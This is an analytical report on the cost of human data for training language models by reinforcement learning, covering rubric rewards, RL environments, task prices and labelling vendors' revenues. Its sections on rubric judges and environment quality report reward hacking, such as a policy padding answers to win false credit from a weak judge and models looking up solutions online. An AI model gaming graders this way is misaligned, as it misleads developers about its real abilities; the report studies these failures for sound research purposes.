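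Training also reduced variety. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. With 16 attempts, however, the trained model solved 40% and the base model 30%. Zhang and colleagues worked with a small model and limited its answers to 8,192 tokens, an eighth of R1-Zero's final limit, so their results may understate how much a long run can add.

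*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training can create new abilities by improving simpler ones and combining them. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 70% of the time solves the whole problem in 2.8% of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem in 60% of attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but with enough steps it might never get them all right in any realistic number of attempts. Whether solving such problems after training counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

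*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts that standard training usually doesn't take a model beyond what its base model can already do, but argues that training on a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, can do so. On this view, the limit comes from the choice of training problems, not from the automatic reward.

DeepSeek's results fit parts of both accounts. Early attempts to train models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters this way did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, which suggests that the base model needs considerable ability to start with. R1 reached 59% on the same exam in its first stage, after training on a few thousand rewritten solutions, which is hard to explain unless the base model was already close to that level. DeepSeek writes of unlocking the potential of pretrained models, but also claims that R1-Zero developed new strategies.

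Some of that potential may have come from other companies' models. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it did not add them deliberately. To test whether its method depended on text from reasoning models, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The method can therefore work without examples from o1, at least on a model that specialises in mathematics.

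A more reliable first answer is valuable to a developer whether or not the ability is new, because users usually ask a question only once. The dispute matters more for DeepSeek's claim that learning from people limits what a model can do. If R1-Zero mostly learned when to use reasoning methods that its base model had already picked up from the web, then people supplied many of those methods, in text that DeepSeek did not have to pay annotators to write.

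## Rubrics and RL environments: paying people to write the tests

DeepSeek could take R1's mathematics questions, with their answers, from existing exams and competitions. Most professional work has no such stock of solved problems. A developer that wants a model to advise patients or build a financial spreadsheet needs people to write the tasks and a way to grade them.

Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled crowdworkers to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Mercor profits from this shift, but *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) also reports that developers were hiring people with PhDs to write hard questions and rubrics.

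### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric divides the quality of an answer into criteria that a judge model can mark as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale, turned these marks into a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets its criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the key, this is the same as RLVR.

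One of their questions concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but giving that much so quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. Suppose one answer calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it, while another recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but skips the calculation:

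| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps, then the safer dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Interprets the blood results | 0.3 | Met | Met |
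| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in all** | **2.0/5.3 = 0.38** | **3.6/5.3 = 0.68** |

The safer answer scores higher, but the dangerous one still gets over a third of the marks. If every answer in a group recommended the full dose, training would favour whichever met the most other criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which avoids fixed weights and gave the best results overall.

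### The physicians behind HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical test released in 2025, shows how much expert work a set of rubrics can take. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. More than 260 physicians wrote the rubrics, according to Patel and Kourabi. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, so an answer can lose points for doing something harmful (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

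That is nearly ten criteria per conversation and about 185 per physician. If each criterion took five minutes at an illustrative $150 an hour, writing them all would have cost $600,000, or $120 per conversation.

The physicians only had to write the criteria once. If a developer trained on all 5,000 conversations with 16 rollouts for each, one pass would need about 768,000 judgements. Paying physicians to make them, at a minute each, would cost $1.9 million, three times as much as writing the rubrics.

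### Does training on rubrics work?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, but the judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
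| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that could see a reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians'. Scale sells expert labour, so this result goes against its commercial interest. But somebody still had to supply or approve the reference answers, and the model's rubrics did worse without them.

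GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the finished models, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A separate experiment on science questions partly addresses this concern. On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, rubric training beat direct scoring by up to 7% in relative terms.

The Chinese developer Moonshot used rubrics on a much larger scale for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025. To teach K2 to use software tools, Moonshot generated tasks with rubrics, had models attempt them, and fine-tuned K2 only on the attempts a judge marked as successful. For creative writing and other subjective tasks, K2 compared its own answers using rubrics, some written by Moonshot's staff, and these comparisons supplied the reward. Moonshot also kept training K2's judging ability on tasks with verifiable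 rewards, so that its judging would improve along with its answers.

K2 completed 65.8% of the telecom tasks in a customer-service benchmark, compared with 32.5% for the version of DeepSeek-V3 available at the time. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes, ahead of every other open model. These results reflect all of K2's training, so they don't measure how much the rubrics contributed.

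### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

A later study from Scale, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), suggests that GPT-4o-mini was a poor choice of judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same small model already tuned to follow instructions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met and counted how many of those marks a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

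The share of false credit on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

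Even a strong judge did not solve the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges asked for their overall opinion preferred the model from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy learned to include more. The overall opinions also came from AI judges, which have their own biases, but these opinions went against AI judges' usual preference for longer answers.

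Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers often choose weak judges because they are cheaper. In this experiment, using a weak judge made the reward much less reliable.

### What an RL environment contains

For tasks that require taking actions, such as booking a room or fixing a program, the developer needs an RL environment. Barber and Denain describe how these environments work in an article for the research group Epoch AI, which draws on interviews in early 2026 with 18 people at environment companies and AI developers.

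In an RL environment, the setting is a simulated website, a set of files or other software, and the actions the model may take in it, such as clicking or running code. The task is an instruction, and the grader is a program or judge model that scores the result. In a copy of Airbnb, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader would check the model's answer. One copied website can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments often have only one task each, because setting up another software project is relatively cheap.

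Demand was still greatest for coding, but the main growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) also lists chip design, tax and medical records, and reports growing spending on photography, music and design.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought work on mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Another said that these tasks are easy to create but help less with other skills. If developers had mainly wanted cheap feedback, they would have had little reason to move from mathematics to office work, which is much harder to grade. The move is therefore better evidence that they wanted more capable models than that they wanted to cut labelling costs.

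### What tasks cost, and why good ones are scarce

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and a few complex software tasks cost up to $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, but an interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

If a website copy supports 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies and that buyers can reuse them for later models.

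Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. A model might, for example, look up the solution online or find the corrected code in a later version of the same project. One founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader secure.

Tasks also have to be difficult but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so even a perfect grader is useful only for a limited time.

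One founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work. A researcher at a newer AI company said it is hard to make sure that contractors don't just have a language model do the work. Automatic grading removed the wait for human judgements, but developers then had to wait for people to write good tasks. This shortage could limit even a developer with unlimited money.

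### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a task because they will spend thousands of dollars training on it. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments, so it benefits if buyers accept this argument. They calculate the lifetime cost of computing for one task as follows:

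tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts × uses = 500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 × 5 = $2,400

This was a forecast for about August 2026. When they published it a year earlier, rollouts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480.

Erdil and colleagues say that DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question for R1, but DeepSeek's paper reports 16, which lowers the forecast to $600. The $15 is also a retail price, which xAI charged for Grok 4's output. They use it because a developer could sell the same computing to customers instead. That is reasonable if customers would buy all of it, but otherwise the true cost is lower.

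Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an estimate that the computing for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. A commenter thought this was 10 to 100 times too low.

The number of rollouts can reverse the conclusion. Suppose half of all $100 tasks are usable, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks, and that the developer discovers the bad ones only after training on them. Dividing the cost of the task and its computing by the usable share gives:

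| Computing per task | Cost per usable task, buying at $100 | Cost per usable task, buying at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 (64 rollouts) | $5,000 | $3,778 |
| $600 (16 rollouts) | $1,400 | $1,778 |

The expensive tasks are better value than the cheaper ones at 64 rollouts, but not at 16. Mechanize also assumes that paying more gets a better task. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. About halfway through that period, most tasks still cost $2,000 or less.

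### The human cost of one graded rollout

Mechanize's assumptions also allow a comparison with the older method of paying people to judge answers. If the price of a task pays for human work, the human cost of grading one rollout is:

price of the task / (rollouts × uses)

| Price of the task | 64 rollouts, five uses | 16 rollouts, five uses |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.63 | $2.50 |
| $2,000 | $6.25 | $25.00 |

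With 64 rollouts, a grade from an RL environment costs about as much as one human comparison ($1 to $10), and with 16 rollouts it often costs more. These figures are upper limits, since part of the price covers the vendor's profit and other expenses. But one human comparison covers two answers and can help train a reward model that scores many thousands more, so RLHF is probably still cheaper per scored rollout.

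Developers therefore don't save money compared with the preference data they used to buy, but they save a great deal compared with having people grade the same work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers investment-banking tasks that take a banker five hours on average. The rubric for a typical task has 104 criteria. If a banker needed two minutes per criterion at $100 an hour, grading one attempt would cost $347. Grading 320 attempts would cost about $111,000 and take over 1,100 hours, for a task that might cost $2,000 to buy.

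Human grading of such tasks would therefore be too expensive and too slow for a large training run. Developers could have kept buying cheap comparisons of chat answers, though, so cost and time don't explain why they wanted to train on five-hour banking tasks. They probably wanted models that could do that work.

Having an AI grade attempts against a long rubric also adds a substantial cost to each attempt, unlike checking them against an answer key. Dücker and colleagues, who work for Handshake AI, another supplier of experts, paid $14.36 to generate 24 attempts. Grading them with AI cost between $9.81 and $80.92, or $0.41 to $3.37 per attempt. At those prices, grading 320 attempts would cost $131 to $1,079 per task, on top of the price of the task.

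### Tasks written by models

In 2026 several groups tried to remove people from task writing as well, and reported very low costs. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes 1,118 practice apps with graders, built for $302 in all, or 27 cents each. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports a cost of $80 for 1,040 environments, under 8 cents each. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports about $1 per accepted computer-use task. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses recreated websites with automatically written tasks and graders as an alternative to $20,000 copies.

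Some reported costs leave out much of the work. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports using about 4,000 tokens per task, which would cost 6 cents at $15 per million tokens, but this covers only building the environments, not turning candidates into accepted tasks. For *EnactToM* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand what others know, each candidate cost $0.74 to generate, but each accepted task cost $9.70 because the developers kept only about one in 13.

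A task can pass automatic checks and still be bad. About 17% of the GUI-Genesis environments failed their own checks, but the developers kept them. For ScaleCUA, 94.5% of the generated graders ran, but that doesn't show that they graded correctly.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes 555 automatically built machine-learning research tasks that had passed verification. GPT-5 produced no valid solution to 13% of them in up to 256 attempts. For another 22%, its solutions were valid but never beat the starting result. Some of these tasks may be hard rather than broken, but a developer training a model like GPT-5 on them would use a lot of computing power and learn little.

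In *AutoGym*, Amazon researchers Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) tried to prevent such failures by having a model plan the solution and grading criteria before building the environment. In one example, a manager asks whether suppliers in Asia are "hitting the mark". The correct answer is that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, arrived on time, below the 90% target. The model also planted traps, such as an 85% target for something else and a delivery log that shows only 50 rows at a time. Software then computed the answer from the finished data rather than taking it from the plan.

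The method costs $2 to $8 per task, and the team estimates that experts would cost $500 to $1,000. The team kept 80 to 92% of the tasks after repairs. In one set, 57% of the tasks seemed hard for Claude Opus 4.6 before repairs and 39% afterwards, so some of the apparent difficulty came from errors in the tasks.

AutoGym's tasks were more often at a useful difficulty for training than those in a set written by experts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.3 and 0.8 on 35% of tasks in AutoGym's easier setting, compared with 12% of the expert-written tasks and 6% of those from a rival generator, whose tasks were mostly too easy.

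People still inspected every task that Noronha and colleagues kept for the office-work sets, and the $2 to $8 per task doesn't include the cost of their time. If an inspection takes half an hour at $50 an hour, each task costs about $27 to $33. If each task is then used five times, with 64 rollouts each time, that is 8 to 10 cents per rollout, compared with at least 63 cents for tasks at the prices Barber and Denain report. Noronha and colleagues tested training on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the tasks are good enough for the largest models.

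Automatic methods already work on a large scale in coding, because programmers have published both the problems and the tests. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Most other professions have no comparable public record. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics, although they expected models to take over more of this work.

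## Total spending on human data since 2023

The companies that supply people to label data have grown since 2023, though they should have lost business if developers had adopted AI judges and automatic checks mainly to spend less on people. Scale, which labelled solutions step by step for OpenAI, had revenue of $335 million in 2023 (BOND, *Trends in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and just under $1 billion in 2025 (Forbes, *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Mercor, which started in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information.

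### What the vendors earned

Press reports on these companies mix three kinds of figure. Revenue is what customers paid during a period. An annualised rate scales up revenue from a recent month or so to a full year, so at a growing company it exceeds revenue for the past year. A forecast is the revenue the company expects, or the revenue it wants investors to expect.

Scale's annualised revenue rate, actual revenue and forecast differed widely. The company told Fortune (2024) that it expected an annualised rate of $1.4 billion by the end of 2024, and the rate reached $1.5 billion. But The Information reported that revenue for the whole year was about $870 million, roughly 15% below Scale's target. Scale then forecast $2 billion for 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025), but brought in less than half of that.

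Scale's poor 2025 is weak evidence that developers wanted less human data. Meta bought 49% of the company that June, which gave Meta's rivals a good reason to take their work elsewhere. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*.

The figures for Surge AI, Scale's main rival, are less reliable. Sacra, which estimates the revenue of private companies, put Surge's annualised revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters report that Surge's annual revenue was above $1 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives the only full-year figure for 2025, $1.4 billion.

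Mercor's growth is better documented. Its annualised revenue was $100 million in March 2025 and over $450 million that September, according to another SiliconANGLE article (2025). Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that it reached $2 billion in June 2026. That rate implies revenue of about $167 million in June, more than a quarter of the total for the half-year. Mercor expects a rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), which summarised The Information's reporting.

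| Vendor and period | Revenue | Annualised rate | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, 2023 | $335 million | | | BOND |
| Scale, 2024 | $870 million | $1.5 billion at year end | Over $1 billion in revenue | Bloomberg Law, The Information |
| Scale, 2025 | Just under $1 billion | | $2 billion in revenue | Forbes, Bloomberg Law |
| Surge, 2024 | | $1.2 billion (estimate) | | Sacra |
| Surge, 2025 | $1.4 billion | | | Moreau |
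| Mercor, 2025 | About $361 million | Over $450 million in September | | The Information, SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | $614 million | $2 billion in June | $2.8 billion rate at year end | The Information, Lazarus, Zhidongxi |

We calculated Mercor's 2025 revenue in the table from The Information's report that the $614 million was 70% more than the company's revenue in all of 2025 ($614 million / 1.7 ≈ $361 million).

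The $2 billion rate fits what Mercor says it pays workers. In August 2026 the company said it paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year. According to Zhidongxi, contractors receive around two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, which implies annual revenue of about $2.2 billion.

These revenues include the money that vendors pass on to contractors. Mercor says that Surge and Scale count revenue the same way, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. Including that money would exaggerate the vendors' own earnings, but it gives the right measure of what developers pay.

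The three vendors together took in about $2.8 billion in 2025. For 2026, *A Stargate for Data*, by Will DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, puts spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year. DePue doesn't explain the estimate, but it is plausible. Mercor's June rate, plus Surge and Scale at their 2025 levels, comes to $4.4 billion, so growth at Surge and Scale and sales by smaller vendors would have to supply the other $2.6 billion. One smaller vendor, Invisible, had already reached an estimated $134 million in 2024, according to Sacra's *Scale AI's 2023 Funding-Fueled Surge*. An undated feature, *Feeding the machine*, cites investors and industry insiders who put spending at over $10 billion a year, mostly from about five companies.

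Vendor revenue is an imperfect measure of spending on language models because it includes other work. Scale's revenue in 2022 came mainly from labelling for self-driving cars and defence, and since the Meta deal it has put more of its investment into building AI applications for companies and governments. Mercor's revenue is a closer measure, since about 91% of it in early 2026 came from developers of large AI models. Vendor revenue can also understate spending because it leaves out the developers' own staff. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing" of work on RL environments.

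### What the developers planned to spend

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, citing The Information. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes earlier projections, probably from late 2024, in which the cost of acquiring training data instead fell from $500 million to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade.

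The two sets of forecasts may not cover the same spending, because "training data" can include licences for existing text. If they are roughly comparable, OpenAI first expected to save money on data and then, once reinforcement learning was working well, planned to spend far more. The first forecast fits the labelling-cost explanation, but OpenAI seems to have abandoned that forecast within about a year.

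The $1 billion OpenAI had planned to spend on human data was a small part of its budget. The company spent about $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If OpenAI spent the planned amount on human data, halving it would have saved $500 million, less than 3% of its research and development costs. It would make little sense to accept a worse model for that saving.

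Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025, but its actual spending may have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars a year.

Chinese developers still buy human data from the United States, even though they have smaller budgets and DeepSeek had shown how far a company could get with automatic checks. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The figure is third-hand, from a Forbes report citing two entrepreneurs who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments.

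A result published by Mercor suggests what such buyers hope to gain. Mercor trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, and the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, the training tasks would have cost between $386,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor has an interest in reporting good results, but if the gain is real, a developer with a limited budget could reasonably decide it was worth the money.

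### Did human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing for leading models in 2024. They divided one total by another:

ratio = revenue of labelling vendors / computing cost of final training runs

The numerator covers companies such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The denominator covers models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

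The two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue includes everything that customers bought during the year, whether for a finished model, an experiment or something unrelated to chatbots. The computing total, as Zhu and Kang state, counts only the marginal cost of the final runs, so it leaves out experiments, failed runs and models that were never released. Developers also use human data in experiments and reuse it for later models, so a consistent comparison would count only the data bought for those final runs.

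Barber and Denain instead compare spending on RL environments with all of a developer's research computing. They cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The same approach can be applied to human data as a whole:

2025 revenue of Scale, Surge and Mercor / OpenAI's 2025 research computing ≈ $2.8 billion / $9.5 billion ≈ 0.3

Even this ratio is too high, because it divides many developers' spending on human data by one developer's spending on computing. The estimates also cover different years, but spending on computing would have had to grow more than tenfold between 2024 and 2025 to explain a fall in the ratio from 3.1 to 0.3. Nearly all of the difference comes from what each estimate counts as computing.

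Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. Total spending on labelling can't have grown that much, because Scale alone took in $335 million in 2023, and an 88-fold rise would have brought the industry's revenue to at least $29 billion. The factor is probably an average of the vendors' separate growth rates. For example, if one vendor's revenue grows from $335 million to $870 million and another's from $1 million to $100 million, their growth factors of 2.6 and 100 average 51, but their combined revenue grows by a factor of only 2.9. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor accounts for most of the increase and don't expect such growth to last.

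Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training problems. At $100 per problem, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples at the same price would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing.

The $100 is an assumption about what people would have charged, not a record of what anyone paid. A developer that takes its problems from existing exams or public datasets, as DeepSeek presumably did for R1, pays much less. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing if their assumed price were ten times too high. But if the problems were free, the data would cost almost nothing.

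The comparison is more useful for a group that wants to train one model with published methods. Such a group can skip most of the experiments, and new expert data could easily cost it more than computing. For OpenAI or Google, human data is a growing expense but still small compared with computing.

### From generalists to experts

The same companies now sell different work. In the early 2020s, Scale's contractors drew boxes around pedestrians in images for self-driving cars. Sacra's *Scale Reaches $760M ARR via LLMs* describes how the work moved to ranking chatbot answers and flagging unsafe ones, and later to supplying specialist knowledge for reasoning tasks.

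In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 people from its annotation team. The company was scaling back general roles and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). About a year earlier, Labelbox said that about 20% of its contractors earned over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned over $120. It expected rates for the best experts to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months.

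Advertised rates probably overstate typical earnings. Mercor's $4 million a day, shared among 30,000 contractors, averages about $133 each. That would pay for an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, or 20 minutes at $400 an hour. Most contractors must therefore work short days or earn much less than the advertised rates. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Mercor's network includes more than five million experts, but on these figures fewer than 1% of them are paid on a given day.

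Developers also pay for speed. Mercor kept about 27% of its revenue after direct costs in 2025, and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Developers could avoid that margin by hiring experts themselves, but one founder told Barber and Denain that the main value of the large vendors is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could. Paying extra for speed fits the scalability explanation better than the cost explanation.

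The cuts among generalists and the hiring of specialists may have different causes. A judge model can do much of a generalist's work for a hundredth of the price, so cost may well have contributed to the cuts. But models had also become better than many generalists at the work, as Meta's had at writing answers, which is a reason to stop paying people for it however little it cost. Hiring lawyers at $400 an hour is hard to explain as a way to save money unless each hour now produces far more feedback than before.

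### How cheaper feedback can raise the bill

An hour of expert work can in fact produce far more feedback when a program or judge model does the grading. Total spending may then rise because feedback has become cheaper, as Amodei's argument about computing suggests. If developers respond to a lower price by buying more, the total depends on how strongly they respond:

quantity = k × price^(−e)

spending = price × quantity = k × price^(1 − e)

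Here k sets the overall level of demand, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to price. A lower price reduces spending if e is below 1 and raises it if e is above 1, because buyers then purchase enough extra to outweigh the lower price.

The investment-banking tasks from the discussion of rubrics show how spending on people could rise even as the price per grade falls. Paying a banker to grade one attempt would cost about $347. If a developer instead buys a task for $2,000 and uses it for 320 attempts, each grade costs $6.25. Suppose the developer would have bought 1,000 grades from bankers for $347,000, but now buys 1,000 tasks for $2 million and gets 320,000 grades. The price per grade has fallen by 98%, and spending on people has risen almost sixfold. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.4, and the developer could have made the change purely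 because the new method was cheaper.

Labelling cost could still have been a motive for the move to verifiable rewards and AI feedback, but the growth of Scale, Surge and Mercor rules out the simpler explanation that developers wanted to cut their total spending on people and succeeded.

Alternatively, developers may have wanted more expert work whatever it cost, because they wanted models that could do law, medicine or finance. Rising pay gives this some support, because when price and quantity rise together, buyers must want more than before at any given price. Mercor's annualised rate grew about 4.4 times between September 2025 and June 2026. Even if its average hourly pay had doubled, it would have sold roughly twice as much work, though some of this business probably came from Scale.

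But experts' hourly pay can rise even as the cost of each grade falls. Automatic grading may have made each hour of expert work more valuable, which would lead developers to compete for experts and push up their pay. Distinguishing the two readings would require the price of a usable grade for the same kind of task over several years. If that price fell before purchases grew, cheaper feedback could explain the rise in spending. If it stayed level or rose while purchases grew, developers must have had another reason to buy.

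It would also help to know how developers react when experts in one field become more expensive. A buyer concerned mainly with cost would move to cheaper fields or accept more AI-written tasks, while one that wanted a model able to practise law would keep paying lawyers. Records of purchases within a single field would help even more. For example, they could show how many human judgements of mathematics OpenAI bought before and after o1.

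Almost no information about total spending on human data since 2023 is public. Barber and Denain's task prices come from a single round of interviews, so they can't show a trend. Mercor's count of 30,000 contractors is one of the few figures for quantity, but it doesn't separate people who write tasks from those who grade answers, and there is no comparable count for 2023.
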